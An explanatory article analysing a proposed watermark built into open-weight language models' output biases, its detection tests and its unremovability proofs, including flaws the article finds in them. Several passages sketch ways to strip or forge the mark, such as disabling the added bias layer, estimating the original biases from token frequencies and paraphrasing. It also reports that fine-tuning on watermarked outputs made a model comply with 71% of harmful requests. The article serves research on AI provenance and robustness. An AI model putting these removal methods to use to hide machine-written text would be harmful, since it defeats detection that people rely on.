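# Unremovable watermarks for open-weight language models: the scheme of Christ, Gunn, Malkin and Raykova

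## Why releasing a model's weights defeats ordinary text watermarks

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a language model's output. Readers don't notice it, but software with a secret key can use it to identify the text as machine-written. Developers want watermarks for purposes such as keeping a model's output out of its successor's training data or detecting student essays written by the model. Most proposed watermarks are designed for models that run on the developer's own servers, where users see only the text.

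An open-weight model breaks that assumption. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers set by training, and anyone can download, run and change them, so ordinary watermarks are easy to remove. In October 2024, Christ, Gunn and colleagues proposed a watermark for this setting in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*. They put the mark into the weights themselves and proved that, under certain assumptions about what an attacker knows, nobody can remove it without making the model worse.

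### From scores to words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network takes in the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit. The last layer computes the logit of token i as

ℓᵢ = wᵢ,₀ + (a weighted sum of the layer's inputs)

The inputs change with the context. The number wᵢ,₀ does not. It is the output bias, a fixed amount that token i receives at every step, whatever the text is about. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

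pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Adding an amount b to one token's logit multiplies that token's odds against all the others by eᵇ, while adding the same amount to every logit cancels out. With b = 1, a token that had a 10% chance rises to about 23%, but one that had 99.9% rises only to about 99.96%. So a small change to the logits has a noticeable effect only where several tokens were plausible. Text with many such places has high entropy. A recited poem or boilerplate code has very little, and no watermark of this sort works well on it.

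The network outputs only probabilities for the next token. A short, separate piece of code, called the sampler, draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and calls the network again. The sampler is not part of the weights, and people who run models themselves routinely adjust it, for instance to favour the most likely tokens more strongly.

### The green list

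The best-known text watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, changes the sampler. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. Before drawing each token, the sampler hashes the previous token together with a secret key to get a random-looking number. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. It then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, applies softmax and draws. The green list therefore changes with the previous token.

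The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. If γ = 0.25, a 200-token passage written without knowledge of the key should contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6. In a context where green tokens would have held 25% of the probability, setting δ = 2 raises their share to about 71%. Even a passage with only 100 green tokens, well short of that rate, is about eight standard deviations above the expected 50.

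Gu and colleagues ran these settings on Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta. The median 200-token output had a p-value of 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is the chance that text unrelated to the key would show a signal at least that strong. The watermark also raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a second, larger model predicts the text, from 11.8 to 16.5. Lower perplexity is usually better.

Zhao and colleagues simplified the scheme in a 2024 paper by dropping the hash and using one secret green list for every step of every text. This makes the watermark more robust to editing. Replacing a word now affects only that word's position, whereas with the changing list it also affected the next position, whose list depended on the replaced word.

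The fixed-list watermark adds the same δ to the same green tokens at every step. An output bias works the same way, so a developer could build this watermark into the model by raising the green tokens' biases, without changing the sampler. This wouldn't work with a changing list, because a token's bias is the same at every step. Christ and colleagues name the fixed-list scheme as the closest in spirit to their own bias watermark, which shifts the biases by random amounts of varying size, where Zhao and colleagues used a single δ.

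Undetectable watermarks, which Christ, Gunn and Zamir introduced, avoid reducing the quality of the text. *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass) explains that nobody without the key can efficiently tell marked output from the model's ordinary output, though the first such scheme worked only if long blocks of text stayed unchanged. By 2026, some undetectable schemes could survive random replacement of nearly half the tokens, even in low-entropy text. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) presents an undetectable scheme that also resists forgery and lets the detector recover the original of an edited passage.

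### What happens when the user owns the sampler

Every scheme just described adds its watermark when the sampler turns probabilities into a token. A company that serves the model from its own machines controls this step, but once the weights are public, the user controls it and has the unaltered logits. As Christ and colleagues point out, the user can then skip the watermarking and sample with standard code, which gives the original model's output with no loss in quality.

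Users may omit a watermark without any ill intent. Gu and colleagues note that the software people use to run open models may not turn a watermark on by default, or may not include one. Better cryptography doesn't help, because it protects a mark already in the text, and users don't have to add one. A developer who released a green-list sampler with the weights would also have to release the key, and anyone with the key can replace the green words or insert them into someone else's prose.

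European Union rules do not require anyone to close this gap. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the AI Act's marking duty to generative AI systems, including open-source ones, but not to open-source models that are not themselves systems. The Commission only encourages providers of those models to build marking in. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) likewise encourages model providers to watermark at the model level and sets no separate duty for open weights. To meet the Code's rule against stripping metadata marks, a provider using an open-source licence need only alert users in the documentation.

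### Teaching the mark to the model

If the developer cannot rely on the sampler, the weights must produce watermarked text under ordinary sampling. Gu and colleagues tried to train a model to do this with a procedure they call watermark distillation. A teacher model generates text with a sampling watermark, and a student model learns to write the same way using ordinary sampling.

They did this in two ways. In the first, Llama 2 7B generated 640,000 marked passages of 256 tokens each, and the researchers fine-tuned a second copy of the model on them, which means that they continued its training on the new text. In the second, they skipped the generated passages and trained the student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, after the green-list nudge, on ordinary web text. How well either worked depended heavily on the list. These are the median p-values for 200-token outputs with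 δ = 2, where smaller means easier to detect and unmarked text scores about 0.5:

| Green list | Marking sampler | Student trained on marked text | Student trained on marked probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Set by the previous token | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Set by the previous two tokens | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The students learned the fixed list about as well as the sampler applied it, but barely learned the two-token list. Presumably this is because a constant preference for certain tokens is easy to learn, whereas a preference that depends on a hash of the last two tokens is closer to a giant lookup table. Training on the marked probabilities for five times as long lowered the two-token figure from 0.1 to 0.012, so the two-token list seems to be learnable with more training.

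With the more learnable schemes, the learned watermarks survived every ordinary sampling setting that Gu and colleagues tried, including always choosing the most likely token. They also survived random edits to about 20–30% of the tokens. But when the researchers took student models trained on watermarked probabilities and fine-tuned them on unwatermarked web text, the watermark disappeared.

This weakness is serious because fine-tuning can remove the watermark even when the person doing it has no key and doesn't know the watermark exists, and adapting a model is a major reason people download open weights. Gu and colleagues left the problem to future work. They suggested that distillation might still suit models that users rarely tune further, such as finished chat models. That would help against accidental removal, but not against anyone who wants to remove the watermark.

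### Four kinds of survival and secrecy

The distilled watermark withstood one kind of tampering but failed under another, and different terms describe resistance to different kinds. Robustness means that the detector still flags a marked passage after someone edits the text, provided the edits are not too many. Durability means that the watermark survives ordinary changes to the weights by people who aren't thinking about it, such as fine-tuning the model, merging it with another or storing its numbers at lower precision (quantization). Unremovability means that the watermark survives even when an opponent has the weights, knows about the watermark and is trying to destroy it. Undetectability limits what outsiders can notice, but it doesn't guarantee that they can't remove the watermark.

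Gu and colleagues' distilled model is therefore robust, but its watermark is clearly removable. The undetectable schemes' watermarks are no harder to remove once the weights are released, because the sampler adds them.

Christ and colleagues define unremovability through a game. A challenger draws a secret key, watermarks some original content (here, a model's weights) and gives the marked version to an attacker, who returns its own version. The attacker wins if the detector no longer finds the watermark and the loss of quality, measured against the original, stays within a set limit. The watermark is unremovable if every attacker with feasible computing power has only a negligible chance of winning, meaning one that shrinks faster than any polynomial rate as the scheme's security parameter grows.

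Without the quality limit, an attacker could succeed by submitting random numbers. A second condition, soundness, requires that the detector almost never flag content made without the key. Otherwise, a watermark whose detector flagged everything would count as perfectly unremovable.

Soundness, however, protects only people who aren't trying to imitate the watermark. Gu and colleagues trained a small model, Alpaca-7B, on watermarked answers from Meta's Llama 2-Chat, which had refused every harmful request in their test. The trained model complied with 71% of those requests, and its harmful answers had a median p-value of 0.002 when tested for Llama 2-Chat's watermark. A positive detection is therefore weak evidence of who is to blame for a text. This is almost unavoidable with open weights, because anyone can run the model.

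### Why some attackers must be left out

Even with the quality limit, no watermark can satisfy this definition against every attacker. Suppose the attacker is a rival laboratory that can train an equally good model. It can discard the watermarked model and use its own, which has no watermark to detect. No watermark design can prevent this, because the rival's model isn't derived from the watermarked one. In the formal game, where Christ and colleagues measure quality by closeness to the original weights, the corresponding attacker already knows those weights and returns them. Zhang and colleagues proved a general result in their 2024 paper "Watermarks in the Sand", which Christ and colleagues cite for the conclusion that a sufficiently strong attacker can remove any language-model watermark.

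A proof of unremovability therefore needs an explicit assumption about what the attacker does not know. This is a fairly modest concession, since most people who download an open-weight model do so because they could not have made one as good. Christ and colleagues represent the attacker's uncertainty as a probability distribution over the original weights, given the marked ones. The wider this distribution is, the harder it is for the attacker to recover the original weights.

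## How the watermark is written into the weights and read from text

The bias watermark is a list of random numbers, unknown to the attacker, that the developer adds to the model's output biases. Christ and colleagues describe the scheme as four short algorithms. Setup draws the list, Watermark adds it to the biases, WeightDetect tests a suspect model's weights for it, and TextDetect tests a passage of text for it.

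### Marking the weights

Setup draws one number for each of the n tokens in the vocabulary, independently, from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε:

Δ ~ N(0, ε²I)

The I is the identity matrix, which here means only that the draws are independent and equally spread. The list Δ is the secret key. Watermark adds it to the original output biases w*:

w_wat = w* + Δ

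The developer publishes the model with w_wat and keeps Δ and w* private, because anyone with w* could subtract it from w_wat and get the key, Δ. The other weights are unchanged. Marking a model therefore takes n additions and no training, unlike distillation.

A key number of 0.5 multiplies a token's odds by about 1.65 in every context, and a key number of −0.5 divides them by the same factor. At ε = 0.5, about two thirds of tokens have key numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. About one in twenty has a key number above 1 or below −1, which multiplies or divides its odds by at least 2.7.

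Many current models have no output biases to change. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *OpenMarkX* that the standard Hugging Face code for Llama, Qwen and Mistral models defines the output layer without them. A developer would first have to add a bias term, starting from w* = 0, and anyone who opens the model could see the addition.

### Testing a model's weights

WeightDetect needs the suspect model's output biases, which I will call c in the formulas, along with w* and Δ. It multiplies each token's change in bias by that token's key number, adds up the products and checks whether

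(c − w*) · Δ ≥ τε²n

where τ is a constant between 0 and 1. For the marked model itself, c − w* is exactly Δ, so the left side is the sum of n squared key numbers, or about ε²n. For the original model it is zero.

For example, with 50,000 tokens and ε = 0.5, the marked model would score about 12,500 ± 80. A model whose biases differed from the original's by amounts of the same typical size, but unrelated to the key, would score 0 ± 56. The test separates the two so clearly because it uses all 50,000 key numbers at once.

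WeightDetect also requires c to lie within a set distance of w_wat. Without this limit, biases very far from the original could get a high score by chance, since the spread of the score grows with the distance. The paper gives the limit as ½ε²n in the algorithm and ½εn in the proof that the detector is sound. That proof mistakenly takes the squared length of Δ to be about ε²n², when it is about ε²n. With the correct value, the ½εn limit is too loose. Biases at a distance of 0.4εn from the original would pass it, and with τ = ½ the detector would flag them by chance for about one key in ten. A developer can avoid the problem with a much tighter limit. Subtracting the average from each set of biases first would also make sense, because adding the same amount to every bias changes the distance but not the text.

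### Testing a text

Usually a developer has only a passage and wants to know whether the model wrote it. TextDetect needs only the tokenized passage and the key, not the prompt, the original biases or the model, so it takes very little compute. By contrast, *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) proposes a rival weight-level watermark whose detector has to compute the probability of every token under both the marked and the original model.

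TextDetect reads the tokens in order and keeps a running total. When a token appears for the first time, it adds that token's key number, and it ignores later appearances. Once it has seen a minimum number of distinct tokens, it flags the text as soon as

total ≥ kε²τ_text

where k is the number of distinct tokens so far and τ_text is a positive constant. The threshold grows with k because the expected total for marked text does too.

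The detector counts each distinct token once, because a second "the" has the same key number as the first and adds no new evidence. Suppose a line break appears 40 times in an unmarked 300-token list and no other token repeats. At ε = 0.5, a detector that counted every appearance and treated them as 300 independent draws would set its threshold for a 1% false positive rate at about 20. The line break alone would contribute 40 times its key number, so the actual false positive rate would be roughly one in six.

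Other watermarks have the same problem. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example of unmarked text to which a green-list detector assigned a p-value of 10⁻²¹ because of repeated tokens. The paper's remedy is to score each combination of context and token only once. *ByteMark* (2026) gives the same warning for a watermark that works on bytes. Discarding repeats did little harm in the tests of *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (2025), where about 15–20% of the data was repeated. The harm should be greater for the bias watermark, since common words recur far more often than whole combinations do.

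### Why unmarked text seldom triggers the detector

Christ and colleagues prove that TextDetect is sound for any constant τ_text above zero (their Theorem 4). The argument is short. Take a text written without knowledge of the key. Its first k distinct tokens have k independent key numbers, so their total follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance kε². The chance that it reaches kε²τ_text is at most

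2 exp(−kε²τ_text² / 2)

which shrinks exponentially as k grows. The detector checks the total after each new token and so has several chances to go wrong, but multiplying the bound by the number of checks covers this. (The printed proof gives the variance as kε and an exponent twice as large. Neither slip affects the conclusion.)

The probability here is over the choice of key, with the text fixed in advance. In practice, a developer draws one key and tests many texts with it, and those texts share much of their vocabulary. If 50 of the 100 distinct tokens in a typical English passage turn up in nearly every passage, then with ε = 0.5, about 2% of keys would give those 50 tokens a combined total of 7 or more. With such a key, a threshold meant to flag 1% of unmarked passages would flag about 10% of them. It is therefore safer to set the threshold by running the chosen key on a large sample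 of human text, as Bakshi and colleagues did with unmarked web text.

### Two worked examples

These are illustrative calculations, not results from the paper. First, suppose that the model must choose between four equally likely tokens:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key number | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Probability before marking | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
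| Probability after marking | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Contribution to the mean score after marking | 0.252 | −0.062 | 0.025 | −0.051 |

Before marking, the key number of the chosen token averages zero. Afterwards it averages about 0.16, because the model chooses tokens with high key numbers more often. A single choice can't show whether the model is marked, since the marked model still picks B or D about a third of the time.

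When there are very many equally likely tokens, the average is ε² per token. The key numbers follow a bell curve centred on zero, and marking multiplies the probability of a token with key number x by a factor proportional to eˣ. This shifts the curve's centre to ε² without changing its width.

With ε = 0.5 and a passage of 100 distinct tokens, the total for unmarked text has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 × √100 = 5. For a 1% false positive rate, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, at about 11.6. In marked text where the model had many plausible options for nearly every token, the total averages up to 100 × 0.25 = 25, again with a standard deviation of about 5. The detector would flag more than 99% of such passages.

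Real text gives the model less freedom. If the candidates for the next token have probabilities pᵢ, the average score for that token is roughly

ε²(1 − Σpᵢ²)

when ε is small. The expression is close to ε² when many tokens are plausible and close to zero when one is nearly certain, as often happens in computer code. If every token had a 90% favourite, 100 distinct tokens would bring the average total to only about 5, and the detector would catch roughly one passage in ten.

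Counting each token once weakens the signal further. A comma will appear in almost any long passage, whether its key number is high or low, so its presence is almost no evidence of the watermark. Most of the evidence must come from less common words, which the model could easily have left out.

The detection guarantee assumes that enough of the model's choices are close to evenly spread over the plausible tokens. *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (Abdalla and Vershynin, 2025) calls the evidence behind the scheme "partially rigorous" and singles out this assumption as strong and hard to verify.

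### Why the shifts vary in size

*Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) uses a fixed green list and detects the watermark by counting green tokens. Christ and colleagues had two reasons to prefer normally distributed shifts to such a list.

The proof of unremovability relies on a symmetry of the normal distribution. A list of n independent normal draws, treated as an arrow in n dimensions, is equally likely to point in any direction. A list whose entries can take only two values doesn't have this symmetry.

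The other reason is that the sizes help detection. A token with key number 1.2 is much better evidence than one with 0.1, but a detector that only counts positive key numbers treats them alike. In the 100-token example, about 69 tokens would have positive key numbers if the text were marked and highly unpredictable, against 50 in unmarked text. At a 1% false positive rate, counting would catch about 95% of marked passages, while adding up the key numbers would catch more than 99%. The gap widens when the signal is weak. If half of the 100 tokens were completely predictable, the total would catch about 57% of passages and counting about a third. For small ε, a counting detector needs about 57% more distinct tokens to do as well.

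Christ and colleagues compared the two detectors on text from a marked model. The counting detector had a significantly lower true positive rate (TPR), the share of marked texts that a detector flags.

### How well detection works

The experiments used two of Meta's OPT models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The models continued three prompts, one each for stories, essays and code. The story prompt was "Here is one of my favorite stories: It was a", and the code prompt ended with the word "import". Responses were at most 300 tokens long. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.9, which slightly favours likely tokens, and restricted repeated phrases.

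On OPT-1.3B, TextDetect flagged at least 80% of marked responses when ε was 0.5 or more. A lower rate than the 99% calculated above for wide-open text is expected, since the responses include code and many have fewer than 100 distinct tokens. The figure also leaves out responses with fewer than 20 distinct tokens, on which the detector would do worst. The test used only three prompts, and Christ and colleagues say they wanted to show feasibility and had not looked for the best settings.

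Later tests on stronger models gave higher rates. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, marked Llama 2 7B with ε = 0.6 and detected 98% of 200-token news continuations at a 5% false positive rate. Their detector is slightly different because it adds up the key numbers of all tokens, including repeats. Bakshi and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B at a much stricter false positive rate of 0.1%. They detected about 99% of continuations of scientific papers and of texts from BookSum, a book-summary dataset, but only 87–88% of Wikipedia continuations. A green-list sampler also did worse on Wikipedia, at about 91%, perhaps because factual text leaves a model less choice.

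Detection rates depend on how much text quality the developer will give up. When Bakshi and colleagues tuned the bias watermark on Llama 2 7B to give a perplexity of about 13.3, it reached about 87% detection at a 1% false positive rate. OpenStamp reached at least 99.9% at the same perplexity.

Christ and colleagues measured quality by having another language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, score responses out of 100. Unmarked responses averaged 59.9, and they report similar quality for the marked models. Each average covers only 60 responses, however. If individual scores varied by 20 points, which is a guess, chance would move an average by two or three points, which could hide a small loss. Raising ε strengthens the signal, but large shifts made the models repeat themselves, leaving fewer distinct tokens for the detector to use.

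### Editing the text

To test robustness, Christ and colleagues replaced a random share of the tokens in OPT-6.7B's responses with tokens drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary. They found that the watermark was still detectable after moderate substitution.

Random replacements make the watermark harder to detect because they remove marked tokens and add new distinct tokens that carry no signal. Suppose someone replaces 90 tokens of a 300-token passage that had 100 distinct tokens, and 80 of those distinct tokens survive. With ε = 0.5, the average total for wide-open text falls from 25 to 20, while the threshold rises from 11.6 to about 15. The detector would still detect the watermark in roughly three quarters of such passages.

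Someone who wants to hide a text's origin is more likely to have another model paraphrase it than to insert random words. When Bakshi and colleagues tested paraphrasing at a 1% false positive rate, the share of passages in which the bias watermark was detectable fell from 99% to about 72% for both models. OpenStamp, which they designed to withstand paraphrasing, was still detectable in 91% of paraphrased passages from Llama 2 7B and 79% from Mistral 7B.

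### When the guarantee becomes useful

The proof guarantees less than these tests might suggest. Christ and colleagues summarise their bound on the chance of missing a marked text as exp(−ε⁴T), where T is the number of distinct tokens. At ε = 0.3, they conclude that the bound is meaningful only if T is at least about 125, but the vast majority of their responses had fewer than 100 distinct tokens. Even at 125, the bound allows the detector to miss 36% of marked texts. Lowering that to 1% would take about 570 distinct tokens at ε = 0.3, or 74 at ε = 0.5.

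The detector can work even when the bound is weak. For high-entropy text with 100 distinct tokens and ε = 0.3, the average total would be 9 against a threshold of about 7, so the detector would catch about three quarters of passages. But the theorem guarantees very little for paragraph-length text with a faint watermark, so the evidence for detection there has to come from calculations like this one and from experiments.

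## What the unremovability proof assumes, and where each assumption can fail

Detection is of little use for open weights if an attacker who holds them can take the watermark out. Christ and colleagues prove that this is hard, first for WeightDetect and then for TextDetect. The proof for WeightDetect uses the removability game. Here the attacker receives the marked biases w_wat, returns other biases, z, and wins if WeightDetect doesn't flag z and z lies within a set distance of the original biases w*. By their Theorem 1, the attacker has only a negligible chance of beating WeightDetect when that distance is

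ℓ(n) = εn / √(log n)

The theorem assumes that, after seeing w_wat, the attacker's belief about w* is a normal distribution with centre w_wat and variance ε² for each token. (The printed theorem gives the centre as 0, but the paper's overview puts it at w_wat, as the proof requires.)

### Crossing a plane without knowing where it is

The points w* and w_wat lie in a space with one dimension per token. The distance between them is the length of the key, about ε√n, or 112 for ε = 0.5 and n = 50,000. WeightDetect's main test divides this space with a plane perpendicular to the line between the points and counts everything on w_wat's side as marked. With τ = ½, the plane lies halfway between them, so an attacker who knew the direction of w* could cross it by moving only 56.

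An attacker with the assumed belief has no idea of the direction. Write u for the attacker's change to the biases and v for w* − w_wat. The score is then

‖v‖² − u·v

The first term is about ε²n. The second has mean 0 and standard deviation ε‖u‖, because almost all of any change is perpendicular to the watermark, where it damages the model without lowering the score. To bring the score below the threshold, u needs a length of order εn/√(log n), where the √(log n) allows for lucky guesses. Embedding the watermark took a change of only ε√n, so removing it takes a change √(n/log n) times as large. For 50,000 tokens that is about 68 times, ignoring constants, or 57 with the base-2 logarithms that the paper uses.

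The limit stated in the paper is slightly too large. With τ = ½ and 50,000 tokens, a random change whose length equals the limit would push the score below the threshold about 5% of the time, and this probability shrinks too slowly with n to be negligible. The proof works for limits that grow a little more slowly.

The definition of unremovability considers only attackers with feasible computing power, but the proof never uses that restriction. It relies on the geometry of the normal distribution, whereas most cryptographic proofs rely on a problem that nobody can solve quickly. A faster algorithm therefore can't break the proof, which depends instead on what the attacker believes about w*.

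### What the attacker already knows

The assumed belief suits someone who knew nothing at all about w* beforehand, and to whom a bias of 5 million seemed as likely as a bias of 5. Real attackers know more. Suppose that the attacker expects w* to lie around some guess μ, with a standard deviation of s per token. The best estimate of w* is then a weighted average:

(s² w_wat + ε² μ) / (s² + ε²)

If the attacker uses these biases, a fraction s²/(s² + ε²) of the WeightDetect signal remains on average. The table shows the effect, using calculations that are not from the paper. Its last column uses the earlier example of high-entropy text with 100 distinct tokens, ε = 0.5 and a 1% false positive rate.

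| Attacker's uncertainty | Signal left | Distance from w*, relative to w_wat's | Passages that TextDetect flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 2ε | 0.8 | 0.89 | 95% |
| s = ε | 0.5 | 0.71 | 57% |
| s = ε/2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 9% |
| s = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

In every row, the attacker's model is closer to w* than the one the developer released, so removing part of the watermark improves the model by the paper's measure.

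An attacker who will accept some loss of quality can go further and return the guess μ itself, which doesn't depend on the key and so carries no signal. Its distance from w* is about s√n, and Theorem 1 permits a distance of about 68ε√n, so this attack succeeds whenever s is below 68ε. At ε = 0.5, it works for any attacker who can guess the biases to within about 34, even though a shift of that size multiplies a token's odds by roughly 6 × 10¹⁴. The theorem still holds because its premise excludes such attackers, but it's hard to think of anyone who would satisfy that premise.

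The case s = 0 occurs in practice. Gloaguen and colleagues observe that no prominent open model architecture has output biases, so the developer must add a layer for them, and an attacker can remove the watermark by switching that layer off. Since w* is zero, the published biases are the key, and anyone who copies them can also forge the watermark. Starting from random decoy biases wouldn't help, because an attacker could delete the whole layer and restore the better, original model. GaussMark, a related scheme by Block and colleagues, avoids the extra layer by adding noise to existing weights, but its detector has to run the model.

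The premise also fails if the original weights are public, for instance because the developer released an unmarked version earlier.

Even when w* is secret, an attacker may be able to estimate it from the rest of the model. Ordinary training adjusts each output bias until the average probability the model gives a token matches that token's frequency in the training text. Marking breaks this match, making a token with key number 0.5 up to 1.65 times as likely as it should be. An attacker could run the marked model over a large sample of human text, see which tokens it predicts too often and lower their biases until the match returns. For a token that occurs 100 times in the sample, the chance error in the corrected bias would be roughly 0.1, well below an ε of 0.5. This attack is only a sketch and hasn't been tested, and it would work less well on chat models, whose later training moves them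 away from ordinary text. But it doesn't require the attacker to train a rival model, the possibility that Christ and colleagues give as their reason for limiting the attacker's knowledge.

### Distance as a measure of quality

Theorem 1 measures quality by straight-line distance from w*, which is a poor guide to how the text reads. Raising the comma's bias by 10 moves the model a distance of 10, less than a tenth of the key's length, and would make it write little except commas. Raising every bias by 10 moves the model about 2,240 but has no effect on its output. The measure also treats w* as perfect, so it counts an attacker's improvements to the model as damage.

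A second problem is that WeightDetect does not flag biases that are too far from w_wat, and the proof of Theorem 1 leaves this rule out. The algorithm sets the cut-off at ½ε²n, which is 6,250 for ε = 0.5 and n = 50,000. If an attacker moves the biases slightly farther than that in any direction, WeightDetect will report no watermark. The attacker then wins, because the theorem allows a quality loss of up to about 7,600.

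The looser limit of ½εn, which appears in the proof of Theorem 2, closes this loophole but doesn't make the proof valid. Theorem 2 states that WeightDetect is sound. Its proof relies on the claim that any biases fixed in advance almost certainly lie more than ½εn from w_wat. In this example ½εn is 12,500, but the original biases lie only 112 from w_wat. This discrepancy comes from the mistake about the key's length described earlier. WeightDetect still wouldn't flag the original model, whose score is zero, but the proof doesn't show this.

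Both theorems look repairable. A developer could set WeightDetect's limit at ten times the key's length, and the theorem could allow the attacker a quality loss of up to about nine times that length. With τ = ½, removing the watermark with a blind change would then require a chance deviation of about 11 standard deviations, as would a false alarm. This is weaker than a factor of 68, but still a strong result against an attacker who has no idea where w* lies.

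### From the weights to the text

Developers will more often have text than weights, so Theorem 3 matters more in practice. Under this theorem, TextDetect will flag text from the attacker's altered model with overwhelming probability if the text has enough distinct tokens and several other conditions hold.

The proof assumes that the attacker changes only the output biases. Christ and colleagues argue that this loses little generality, since anyone who removed the watermark by changing other weights could use the resulting model to learn which changes to the biases would also remove it. They leave a formal version of this argument to future work. The argument is plausible, but an attacker could also learn those changes from any other source of good unmarked text, such as human writing.

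The theorem also requires that, at a fixed fraction of positions, all plausible tokens have fairly similar probabilities. A constant c₁ measures how far these may depart from equal probabilities, and c₂ measures how far the attacker's probabilities may exceed the original ones. By Lemma 2, the average key number of a chosen token is then at least about c₂ε²/c₁. If ten tokens are plausible and their probabilities range from 1% to 50%, c₁ is 10 and the guaranteed average falls to a tenth of ε² or less. For small ε, the actual average would be more than half of ε², so the bound still holds in this example but is loose.

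The proof also assumes that the attacker's changes barely alter the sum in the softmax denominator. Christ and colleagues argue that an attack that changed this sum a lot could be rescaled into a smaller one. The proof then replaces eˣ with 1 + x and assumes that the error is very small for every token. At ε = 0.5, the largest of 50,000 key numbers is about 2.1, and the error there exceeds 4, even in the unaltered marked model. Putting this error into the lemma gives an error term of about 1.6 against a signal of 0.25, so the bound gives no guarantee.

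Finally, the theorem assumes that the key numbers of the distinct tokens in a text are independent. Christ and colleagues regard the exceptions as degenerate. But counting only each token's first appearance also creates dependence. If a text is long enough to use every plausible word, its total is the same whether or not the model was marked.

The algebra also has errors. The main text gives the lemma's bound as c₁ε²/c₂, which would make the watermark stronger in less random text, but the appendix and Theorem 3 use c₂ε²/c₁. More seriously, the proof applies an upper bound to every term of a sum, even though the inequality reverses for the negative terms. Suppose two tokens have key numbers 1 and −1, original probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, and equal probabilities in the attacker's model. The proof would then require 0.42 to be no greater than 0. The copy of the paper on the Cryptology ePrint Archive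 has the same errors, and no corrected version seems to have appeared.

The lemma would still fail if that step were corrected, because its conclusion conflicts with the assumed belief. The belief is that, to someone who has the published model, the key numbers still look like fresh draws with mean zero. The attacker's text depends only on the published model, the attacker's changes and chance, so under this belief it would be independent of the key. By the soundness result for TextDetect (Theorem 4), the detector would then almost never flag it. The same reasoning applies to text from the unaltered marked model, yet TextDetect flagged most such responses in the tests described earlier. Real published weights must therefore reveal something about the key, presumably because the words a marked model overuses tend to be the ones the developer raised.

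Theorem 3 thus has no valid proof from its stated premises, but Theorem 4 is unaffected. A sound replacement would have to assume an attacker with partial knowledge. The penalty for removing the watermark would then depend on s, the attacker's uncertainty, and could be far below the factor of 68.

There is also a gap between the proved bound and the figure of exp(−ε⁴T) that Christ and colleagues quote for the chance of missing a text with T distinct tokens. If the detector waits for all T tokens, the printed proof gives

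2 exp(−√T ε⁴ τ_text² / 2)

With ε = 0.5 and τ_text = ½, this bound drops below 1 only once the text has about 7,900 distinct tokens. Standard results for normal variables would give a much better bound under the same independence assumption, so this weakness is probably fixable.

### Attacking with random noise

Christ and colleagues also tested removal in practice by adding further random noise to the biases of watermarked versions of OPT-6.7B, with a standard deviation of 1, 2 or 5 times ε.

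| Noise added | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 × ε | Detection stayed above 80% for ε of 0.6 or more |
| 2 × ε | At ε = 1, quality fell to 0 out of 100, with detection still at 50% or more |
| 5 × ε | Quality was close to 0 for ε of 0.6 or more, and detection mostly failed |

Detection failed under the heaviest noise because the models' output was so repetitive that most responses had fewer than 20 distinct tokens, which made the models useless to an attacker.

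But random noise is a weak test, because it is as likely to raise the inner product with the key as to lower it, so on average it leaves the WeightDetect score unchanged. With 50,000 tokens, even noise of 5ε typically moves that score by only about 2%. The experiment therefore confirms the geometry of Theorem 1 without testing its premise. A better test would pull the biases towards a sensible guess, which lowers the score and can also improve the text. Gloaguen and colleagues similarly object that the paper considered only random adversaries.

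### A version based on a hard problem

Abdalla and Vershynin, who questioned the assumption that plausible tokens are about equally likely, also object that the one about the softmax denominator is hard to verify. They offer a cleaner bound for detection. If p* is the probability of the most likely token before marking, and ε is at most ½, the average key number of the chosen token is at least

ε²(1 − p*) / 1200

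This requires only some uncertainty about the next token, not near-equal probabilities. But the constant is so small that, if p* averages ½ and ε = 0.5, the theorem guarantees detection at a 1% false positive rate only for texts of more than 200 million tokens. Christ et al. say they didn't try to optimise the constants. For small ε, the true average is at least ε²(1 − p*).

To extend the bound to a whole text, the scheme draws a new perturbation for every token. Each perturbation is normal noise plus or minus a faint pattern spread evenly over k secretly chosen tokens. The detector uses only the noise as its key. If a conjecture called k-BPC is true, any efficient algorithm needs about k² perturbations to learn the pattern, although an inefficient one could learn it from far fewer.

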